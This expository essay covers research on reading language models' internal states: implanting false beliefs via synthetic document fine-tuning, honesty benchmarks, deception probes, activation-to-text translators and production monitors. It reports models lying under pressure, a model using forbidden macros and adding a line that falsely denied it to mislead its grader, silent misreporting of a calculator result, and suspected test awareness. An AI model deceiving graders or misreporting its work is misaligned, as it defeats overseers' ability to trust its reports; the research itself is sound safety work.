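The detectors in these experiments mostly measure how familiar a question is, whether the model is recalling something, and how uncertain it is about the answer. All three depend on the training text. Suppose a tourist brochure gives 1934 as the year the Alder Bridge opened, and two hundred web pages copy it. For a model trained on those pages, the question is familiar, and the model recalls the year as it would any other fact and answers "1934" every time. If the date is a misprint and the bridge opened in 1932, the answer is false, but the model's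 activations and the entropy of its answers are the same as if the date were right.

A model's confident recall of a famous person's birth year is good evidence that the year is correct, because birth years repeated on many pages are usually true. But on topics where most pages repeat a misconception, confident recall may be evidence that the answer is false.

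## Experiments that implant false facts and read the model again

Researchers can deliberately create the situation that the misprint in the tourist brochure created by accident. They train a model on thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then read its activations again. This changes the model while the world stays the same, the reverse of the original bridge example. Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F, and training a model doesn't change that. If a probe's score for "bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F" goes up after the training, the score must depend on what the model has read.

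This reasoning assumes that retraining does not change what the sentence means. The retrained model still uses "cake", "oven" and "Fahrenheit" much as it did before, and nearly all the text from which it learned these words is unchanged. Someone who shares Davidson's view that beliefs are mostly true might suggest that the model now means something else by "cake", but it is simpler to say that it now represents something false about cakes.

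### Three ways to implant a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest method is prompting. For each claim, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second method, mechanistic editing, changes the model's weights directly. The researchers look for the layer that links a subject, such as the best temperature for baking cakes, to "350°F", and adjust it so that the subject leads to "450°F".

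The third method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which means further training on generated documents written as if the claim were true:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. Have a language model think up types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then the full documents, and have it revise them once.
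3. Mix 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the model to predict the next token, as in its original training.

Generating the documents costs about $80 per claim. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims at four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Example of an implanted claim | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
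| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that plainly contradicts it |

### How far the claims spread

A model could repeat a sentence from its training without connecting it to anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the implanted claim affected a model's answers to questions that didn't mention it. They asked the model trained on the baking claim to write code for a smart oven, to explain safety rules about heat in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment (hotter ovens presumably wear out sooner). Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted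 the false claim or the real fact.

Prompted and fine-tuned models often used the implanted claims in such tasks, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. For example, the inverse cube law affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Fine-tuned models also answered in line with the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the generated documents were in English. Mechanistic editing mostly failed these tests. It could change one association but didn't produce a coherent set.

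In one robustness test, the model was told in its prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas fine-tuned models mostly kept it, except for some of the egregious claims. Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests on another model, Qwen3-32B, at most about one in ten reasoning traces switched sides.

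The fine-tuned claims do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use and less well on their standards of coherence and uniformity. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it when solving physics problems, but correctly identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The results for events after the cutoff are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events for this group, and the false version was usually that the event hadn't happened. The model already tended to treat that version as more likely before the training, so its agreement afterwards doesn't show that the training had much effect.

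### What a standard probe reads afterwards

Slocum and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the altered 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 true and false statements about which category a thing belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. These statements were unrelated to the implanted claims. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions with one answer that fitted the implanted claim and one that fitted the real fact. They counted a claim as implanted only when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

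After fine-tuning, the probe favored the false answer over the true one for most of the claims below the egregious level, so a person relying on it would have been misled. A few persuasive paragraphs in the prompt also reversed the scores. Telling the model to question what it had been taught weakened the reversal more in prompted models than in fine-tuned ones.

The fine-tuned models may only have been role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether this kind of fine-tuning has worked in the same ways they check any model's beliefs, so worries about role-play apply here too. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unaltered model to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but, unlike the fine-tuned models, did badly when the prompt also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. They also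 fine-tuned a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and it no longer asserted the claims when the instruction was absent. Role-play therefore seems to produce different results from ordinary fine-tuning, though these tests depend mainly on what the models say.

### Four incompatible worlds

The probe in that experiment was trained after the model had changed. The evidence would be stronger if a truth direction found before the change also gave false readings after it. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) provide such a test in *Social Priors*, a paper mainly about how models treat people. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants. Each set attributes a different motive to most people: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate interests, or simply getting a task done.

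They found a truth direction in the original model by applying Bürger and colleagues' method to true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, and to the negations of both. They kept this direction fixed and used it to score the four descriptions in each retrained model. In each model, the description it had been trained on scored further toward "true" than the other three. This also held, on average, for nine more specific claims belonging to each description.

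As a further check, Kumar and colleagues negated the claims. In all 12 retrained models (three for each description), the score of the model's own description fell and the average score of the other three descriptions rose. A negated claim uses almost the same words, so the direction is unlikely to have been responding only to familiar vocabulary. The training hadn't simply broken the direction either, since its AUROC on 200 new ordinary statements was still between 0.94 and 1.00.

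The four descriptions name different predominant motives for using AI assistants, so at most one can be correct, and none is if no motive predominates. Yet the same direction favored a different description in each group of models, so it can't have favored a correct one in every group, whatever people's real motives are. This is an experimental version of the Alder Bridge example, in which two models trained on conflicting records each made the assertion that fitted its own records. The result concerns only relative scores, so the favored descriptions may not all have scored as high as "Paris is in France".

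The training documents also affected how the models acted. In a simulated game, a model could send money to another player, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Models trained on documents about exploitative users sent less money to an unfamiliar person, and expected less back, than models trained on documents about helpful users.

### A probe trained to catch the falsehoods

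A standard probe might miss something that a better one would find, so Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true facts in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had done no extra training. They trained a linear probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested all 60. They labelled the implanted falsehoods as false during training, so the probe could learn a direction that separates them from truths, if there was one.

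It correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but it missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. For these claims, Slocum and colleagues found no linear difference in activations between the falsehoods and genuine knowledge.

(Their published list of after-cutoff claims complicates this result. It includes the attacks on Minnesota legislators in June 2025 and the detention of Istanbul's mayor that March, both of which happened. If the list is accurate, the documents on those subjects were largely true, and a probe that scored the claims as true was not mistaken.)

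The pattern is roughly what we would expect from the data-processing inequality. A model trained on the inverse cube law was also trained on much accurate physics, so its activations can still carry information about the real law. A model that has seen only invented reports of an event after its cutoff has no information about what really happened, so a probe could detect the falsehood only if something indicated that the reports were invented.

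This also explains why the probe caught egregious falsehoods more easily, since they conflicted more with the rest of the training text. In the larger model, the probability it originally gave the false answer predicted how well fine-tuning would implant the claim on most behavioral measures, accounting for around 60% of the variation. These results suggest that what remains inside a model after such training is largely a record of the claim's conflict with other text. That conflict is useful evidence of falsehood when the other text is accurate. If two hundred web pages gave the wrong year for the Alder Bridge's opening and a new document gave the right one, the same kind of conflict would count against the correct year.

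### Falsity or unusual training?

Even so, the stricter probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. This could mean that a model represents the truth despite its training, or that the probe detected something odd about the training itself. Generated documents differ from ordinary text, and the model is trained on them in one concentrated burst at the end. If the probe responded to that, it would flag a claim because of how the model learned it, whether or not the claim was true.

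The 20 true facts are a control for this. They were implanted the same way, with 40,000 generated documents each, so a probe that classified every recently implanted claim as false would get them wrong. The stricter probe classified them accurately, so it can't have relied only on signs of recent or synthetic training.

Slocum and colleagues also trained the probe without the implanted true facts, so it could use such signs. It then did better on falsehoods about events before the cutoff, though two of the five still largely passed as true, and all those about events after the cutoff still passed. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a trace unrelated to falsity that a probe will use if its training examples allow, but the trace is not enough to expose every implanted claim.

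The control can't remove differences between the documents for true and false claims. The generated documents often present their claims as surprising and use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. To see what the stricter probe had picked up, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with features that another method had found in the same model. Some of these features responded to false statements about geography and history or to conspiracy theories, as one would hope. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, or to things being normal or conventional. The features for false geography and normality had almost equal weights of 0.36 and 0.34.

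If the documents about false claims express more surprise than those about true ones, a probe can separate the two without detecting falsity. A better control would use true facts that sound just as strange, such as the fact that a day on Venus is longer than its year. The stricter probe probably detected a mixture of falsity and oddity, and the existing controls don't show how much each contributed.

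A separate test supports the view that some traces only mark the subject of recent training. Models fine-tuned on the documents alone, without the ordinary web pages, sometimes brought up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues told such models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. They also ran the test with "true" in place of "false". The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both cases.

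Telling a model that the documents were false also did little to prevent the effect. In one variant, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked directly, the model could use the notice to identify a document as untrustworthy. But training on these documents still implanted the claims about as well as training on documents without the notice, except for the egregious claims.

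A trace of unusual training can still be good evidence that a claim is false if most unusually trained claims are false. But suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 claims, of which 950 are accurate updates, such as new prices, and 50 are mistakes. A detector that responds only to the fine-tuning would flag all 1,000, though only 50 are false. To judge how strongly a flag suggests that a claim is false, a user needs to know how reliable the fine-tuning documents were, which requires checking some of their claims.

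### A model that accepts what its prompt states

Synthetic document fine-tuning normally takes a new round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed between special markers in its system prompt. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact between the markers, so the model learned to continue as if the marked text were true. They then tested the model on facts it hadn't trained on.

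In one test, the marked text stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date. It answered 28 years, assuming the current year was 2023. Sutradhar and Roger's "belief rate" is meant to count only responses like this one, which use the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

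On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on facts from two public datasets. A 27-billion-parameter model also usually acted on the marked facts, but in most cases it mentioned where it had found them.

A model that has learned to follow the marked text might still represent it as false. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. It works as follows:

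1. Take the vector h at some layer and consider a tiny change to one of its entries. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that token and at later ones.
2. Record the size of these effects for every pair of entries. The resulting table is a matrix called the Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over many token positions and many texts (a thousand in the original work) to get one matrix J for each layer. Averaging removes effects that depend on a single text.
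4. Multiply h by J, and convert the result into token probabilities in the same way that the model converts its own final vectors.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)),

where norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats h as if it were already a final vector. Suppose vectors have two entries, and the model's final layer uses the first entry to score "false" and the second to score "open". An earlier layer might store the same information the other way round, so that h = (1, 2) there. The logit lens would rank "open" first. If J swaps the entries, then J·h = (2, 1), and the Jacobian lens ranks "false" first. (This ignores the rescaling.)

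Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", or Chinese equivalents, which Qwen models also tend to use. The table gives the average count across the middle layers, just after the model has read a fact between the markers. It compares the original model, the model trained to accept any marked fact, and models each given ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on a single false fact.

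| Model | False fact | True fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact, reading that fact | 0.006 | |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact, reading other false facts | 0.324 | |
| Trained to accept any marked fact | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model's activations differ clearly between false and true facts. After fine-tuning on a single false fact, the words for falsity almost disappear for that fact but still appear for others, so the training hasn't removed the model's general response to falsehoods. In the model trained to accept any marked fact, false and true facts look almost the same.

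In the trained models, the same false statement can produce an internal warning or almost none, depending on whether it is between the markers. With false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, these models' readings were 0.31 to 0.34 when the statement was in the system prompt without markers, and 0.01 or less when it was between them. The original model's readings were above 1.4 either way. Sutradhar and Roger got the same results with a new lens for each trained model, which is evidence against the possibility that training had changed the activations too much for the original model's lens to fit.

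Still, the lens measures what an activation disposes a model to say. The training documents never called the marked facts false, so the training may mainly have removed the disposition to say "false" after the markers. The lens would not detect a representation of falsity that does not affect the model's choice of words. It also reads only concepts that a single token can express. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, similarly distinguishes the representations that the lens picks out from the model's actual "cognitive space", which the lens's creators hope those representations approximate.

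Sutradhar and Roger compared the readings with behavior on 80 facts by having a user twice insist that the model was wrong. The original model stuck to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%, which fits the difference in their readings. But within the trained model, the readings didn't predict which facts it would stick to (correlation 0.03). The lens seems better at comparing models than at judging how firmly a model holds a particular claim.

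### Training against the measure

The trained model still sometimes mentioned the marked text as its source, so Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without ever mentioning the prompt, even in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate on several tests, and the model now stuck to the false facts in 55% of the conversations with a doubting user.

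But the reward was almost the same as the belief rate. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without changing how it represents the facts, which makes the improved rate harder to trust. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 1.0 because the model had nearly stopped writing out its reasoning and so hardly mentioned the prompt.

The lens readings were not part of the reward, which makes them a more independent check. They would lose that advantage if a developer rewarded low readings. A truth probe's scores would also lose it if a developer trained a model to score high. The model could raise its scores by making fewer false assertions or by producing different activations when it makes them, and the scores alone would not show which had happened.

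## Sincerity, and claims a model makes about itself

A reading of a model's internal states might reveal whether the model means what it says about the Alder Bridge, even though a truth probe can't determine whether the bridge is open. An assertion is sincere if it agrees with what the model represents as true, and both the assertion and the representation belong to the model. On the ordinary day and on the day of the cracked cable, the model represents the bridge as open and says that it is open, so it is sincere on both days. The same model trained in the second country is also sincere, because its words and its representation are both about another bridge and still agree.

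A model can also make assertions about its own internal states, such as "I am thinking about a bridge". Whether such an assertion is true depends in large part on activations that researchers can record.

### Honest errors and insincere truths

When a model says that the bridge is open, there are four possibilities:

| What the model represents | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Sincere and true | Sincere but false |
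| Closed | Insincere but true | Insincere and false |

The model's internal states determine which row its assertion falls in, and the actual condition of the bridge determines the column. On the day of the cracked cable, the model is in the top right cell because it has made an honest error. In the earlier example of the cancelled roadworks, it is in the bottom left cell.

A test that only counts true answers does not separate sincere answers from insincere ones. Suppose a model represents the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answer to the other 20, and gives the opposite of the answer it represents 30% of the time in both groups. Of its 100 answers, 56 are sincere and true, 14 are sincere and false, 24 are insincere and false, and 6 are insincere and true, so 62 are true. A second model that always gives the answer it represents, but represents the right answer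 to only 62 questions, gets the same score.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often treat tests of truthfulness as tests of honesty. More capable models know more, so they look more honest on these tests even if they are just as willing to lie. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false and intends the recipient to accept as true.

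### Asking with and without pressure

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a simple proposition with a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The test compares what a model says about the proposition in two situations:

1. A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. The model's answer is its statement, S.
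2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times, and yes-or-no propositions get two further, indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. If they don't, the model has "no belief".
3. A second language model works out which answer each text gives, and a program compares them. The model has lied if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from the correct answer.

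Comparing S and B does not require the correct answer, so in principle someone could measure honesty about questions that nobody can answer yet.

Of the ten models whose lie rates Ren and colleagues list, Grok 2 lied most often (63% of the examples), GPT-4o lied in 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (27%). No model in their main comparison gave explicitly honest answers more than 46% of the time, because many answers were evasive. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the two correlations show that accuracy can increase while honesty decreases.

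The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. Small differences between models' scores don't mean much, because when Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

The test also assumes that the model intends to deceive. Some prompts have the model mislead the user directly, but in others the user asks it to write material that could mislead someone else. A model that drafts a misleading press statement at a user's request may not be asserting anything to that user, who knows what they asked for. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play and silly requests for this reason, and they report that when asked, models often recognized that they had lied.

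Another difficulty is that a pressure prompt could change what the model represents. If the prompt states that new evidence puts the poverty rate at 4%, a model that repeats the figure may simply have accepted it, as prompted models did in the experiments with implanted facts. Ren and colleagues avoided such prompts.

MASK determines a model's beliefs entirely from its answers to neutral prompts, which put no pressure on it to lie. This is reasonable for a model that lies only under pressure. But if training has taught a model to give the same false answer in every situation, it will also give that answer to the neutral prompts, and MASK will record an honest error.

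### Probes for deception

Internal states might expose a lie that a model tells consistently. Sutradhar and Roger cite a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as part of the evidence that linear probes can detect when a model asserts something it internally represents as false.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments about factual questions. Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters wrote the arguments, and the deceptive ones supported plausible but incorrect answers. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models. They were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and over 90% accurate on versions with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps the smallest models often hadn't learned the right answer, in which case what they wrote didn't conflict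 with what they had learned.

Boxo and colleagues also looked for more than one direction. After finding a direction u (scaled to length 1), they could remove it from every activation,

h′ = h − (h·u)u,

then train a new probe on what was left, and repeat. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. A model might store one fact about its own deception in many places. But an argument for a wrong answer also differs from an argument for a right one in other ways, such as how familiar its claims are and how well they fit together, and each difference could supply a direction of its own. If all the deceptive arguments in a test support wrong answers, a probe for wrong answers will look like a probe for deception.

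A deception probe needs examples in which the model asserts something it represents as false, and a researcher can't use the probe to find them without assuming that it works. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, needed such examples because they wanted to know whether models were sincere when they denied being conscious. They made them as follows:

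1. Ask a model yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as "Is it true that humans can get bruises?", and keep only those to which it gives the right answer a probability of at least one half.
2. Ask the remaining questions again with an instruction to always answer "Yes", and once more with an instruction to always answer "No".
3. Train a classifier on the activations to predict the correct answer, whatever the model was about to say.

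The first step shows that the model has the right answer available. In the second step, the model has to contradict that answer about half the time, so a classifier that only predicts the model's next word will fail. Kaiser and Enderby compared three classifiers on questions held out from training. The ordinary linear probe was the most accurate. The other two, Bürger and colleagues' two-direction method and the difference between average activations, were affected more by the instruction.

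A model that answers "Yes" to everything because it has been told to isn't deceiving anybody, so Kaiser and Enderby added questions on which a model's training gives it a reason to be untruthful. Developers train models not to help with crimes, and a model may deny knowing things it very likely knows, such as how people write prompts that get around safety filters. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about cybersecurity attacks and fraud, the linear probe put the probability that the true answer was "yes" close to 1. The other two classifiers didn't diverge from the model's answers in this way.

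The probe's training data included 100 similar questions about drugs, weapons and violent crime, all with the answer "yes". It could have learned that any question asking "do you have knowledge about" something illegal has that answer. A good control would be to ask the model whether it has illegal information it can't possibly have, such as the PIN of a stranger's bank card. If the probe detects insincerity, its output should match the model's denial.

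### Translating activations into text

A probe gives one number for one question that its designers thought of in advance, while newer methods produce sentences. An activation oracle, which Anthropic described in December 2025, is a language model that answers questions about activations. Someone could give it the vector recorded at the end of the sentence about the Alder Bridge and ask whether the model was trying to mislead the user. Researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they know from the original text, for instance from the instructions the model was following. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, object that this leaves only a narrow range of training questions, from which an oracle has to generalize to the questions people care about.

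Their own method does without known answers. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. Record an activation vector h, typically from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text z and computes a vector ĥ from it.
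4. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that let the reconstructor come close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to come closer.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 1.0 between activations and h̄, and 0.3 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 0.7. Both copies' outputs are nonsensical at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin by training them on summaries of the text the model had processed up to that point, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

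The method has already found apparent cases of insincerity. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a programming task without using macros (a kind of shortcut in code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The verbalizer's text described a model thinking about whoever would grade the task and intending that line to mislead them. None of this appeared in the model's written output.

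Another case shows that sincerity depends on which proposition the model is asserting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model had instructions to report results accurately, but it answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. This was true, and presumably sincere, as an answer to the sum, but false as a report of what the calculator returned. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the calculator and went back to that figure. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model wrote the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, also showed that the earlier 491 contributed more to the answer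 than the calculator's 492.

### Checking the translations

A translation such as "the model suspects that this is a test" is an assertion by a language model, and it can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a text about rabbits stands for a vector that has nothing to do with rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

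Taken in their ordinary meaning, though, translations often make false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't make these claims less frequent. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned a passage's general theme rather than its details, and when they came up at several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but too inconsistently to be a good test of any single claim.

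These error rates are all for claims about the input, which anyone can check by comparing the translation with the input. There is no such original for claims about what the model believed or intended. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that translations could make the same kind of mistake in these claims, where it would be harder to catch, and recommends confirming important findings by some other method.

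One such method is to edit a translation and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. In an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, the user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the translations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edited text didn't ask for odd numbers, so the change probably affected what the model represented about the reward and not just its choice of words.

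Sometimes the evidence is outside the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language, and the translations described the model as convinced that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers found prompts in the training data that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

The most delicate use of the translations is to look for suspicions that a model doesn't voice. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well and never mentioned being tested, but the translations included, for example, a remark that the scenario felt constructed. According to Anthropic, translations showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of runs of a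 test about destructive coding, on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

No one can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction. They did. For example, rewriting a test to be more realistic lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the translations respond to something related to testing. But the verbalizer is a copy of a capable language model, and it might itself infer that the scene is a test from an activation that carries the themes of shutdown, adultery and blackmail. A more realistic scenario would make that inference less likely too.

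They sampled 50 tokens from each run and counted the run as aware if the translation at any one of them indicated awareness, so even a low rate of false alarms per token could affect many runs. If false alarms occurred independently at 0.5% of tokens, they would affect 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of runs. The low rate in ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are rarer than this there, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test.

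Two of 50 internal coding sessions were flagged as well, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The concept of a test was active in those sessions, but the model need not have believed it was being tested. Chalmers warns that finding a concept or proposition in a system doesn't establish what attitude the system takes toward it. The same problem arises for a deception monitor when a user asks for help with a crime novel, since the concept of deception can be active without the model deceiving anyone.

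In an auditing game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Because they had planted the motivation, they could check whether an AI agent found it without seeing the training data. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used the translations and in less than 3% when it used other tools.

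### Monitors in production

Some tools translate a model's activations into text. In May 2026, Anthropic considered the translations to require too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because they take hundreds of tokens for every activation. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December such tools had become the basis of monitors that the company runs in production. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

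Lindsey gives reasons for using them anyway. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

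A monitor has to be very accurate to be useful on its own, because most assertions are presumably sincere. Suppose that 1,000 of a million assertions are insincere, and a monitor catches 90% of those but flags 1% of the sincere ones. It will raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve will be correct. Such a monitor could still select conversations for a person or a slower method to examine.

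### Reports of planted states

Researchers can also ask the model what is going on inside it, instead of building a translator. To judge the answer, they need to know the model's state independently, so they change it in a known way. They might subtract the average activation for ordinary text from the average for text about umbrellas, add the resulting vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether it notices anything. If it replies that it seems to be thinking about umbrellas, its report matches the concept they added.

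In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which describes experiments in which vectors were injected into models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues summarize the result as showing that models can sometimes report the content of an injected vector without special training. Kaiser and Enderby mention two later papers that found evidence of introspective abilities in smaller, openly available models. They also describe work on other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models have information about their own behavior that they didn't get from training data alone, and Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found that models can report quantitative features of how they make decisions, and do so better after training.

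A vector for umbrellas might also just make the model more likely to say "umbrella", whatever the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility about one of their own experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that it planned to end with "rabbit", and they edited the translation of its activations so that it was about a mouse. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, but the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. An introspection experiment is more convincing if the model reports something unusual before naming the concept, and doesn't report anything unusual when nobody has added a vector.

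When such a report is correct, something inside the model makes it true. But a complete recording of the activations doesn't include the label "thinking about umbrellas". The researchers chose that label based on the texts they used to compute the vector. To conclude that the model is thinking about umbrellas, and isn't merely inclined to mention them, they need an account of what makes an internal state a thought about something. Counting GPT-3's layers requires much less theory. The model also learned the words "thinking" and "noticing" from people's descriptions of their own minds, so judging its report requires working out which of its internal states, if any, those words refer to.

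### Asking a model whether it is conscious

Kaiser and Enderby asked eight open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families 51 general questions about consciousness, such as "Is it true that there is something it is like to be you?", and more than a hundred about emotions and particular senses. They asked each question about the model itself, language models in general and humans, and also asked negated versions. They then used the classifiers described above to see whether the models represented their answers as true.

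The table gives the average probability of "Yes" on the general questions, first in the model's answer and then according to the linear probe.

| Model | Humans | Language models | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.15 |

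The models' answers attributed consciousness to humans but not to the models themselves, and the probe's estimates matched those answers. When an instruction forced Qwen3-32B to answer "Yes" to everything, the probe's estimate for claims about the model's own consciousness stayed below 0.25. The estimate from the method based on average activations rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, mostly following the forced answer. Kaiser and Enderby regard this as a reason to distrust that method here. They also got similar results with a probe trained on statements about cities, animals and general knowledge, so the finding doesn't depend on training the probe on questions about language models.

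The evidence is weaker for coherence, one of the four standards for belief. For some questions, the two less reliable classifiers rejected both "you are conscious" and "you are not conscious". Small models may not have understood the questions at all. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model assigned a probability of only 0.30 to humans being conscious.

Berg and colleagues reported in 2025 that models claim to have experiences more often when a prompt directs them to focus on their own processing. Kaiser and Enderby tried a similar prompt on Qwen3-32B, and the average probability of "Yes" for the model itself rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while the probe's estimate fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Most of the rise came from a few questions, including whether the model can attend to its own mental states. The prompt also lowered the model's "Yes" for humans from 0.96 to 0.68, so it may have confused the model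 more than it drew out a hidden belief.

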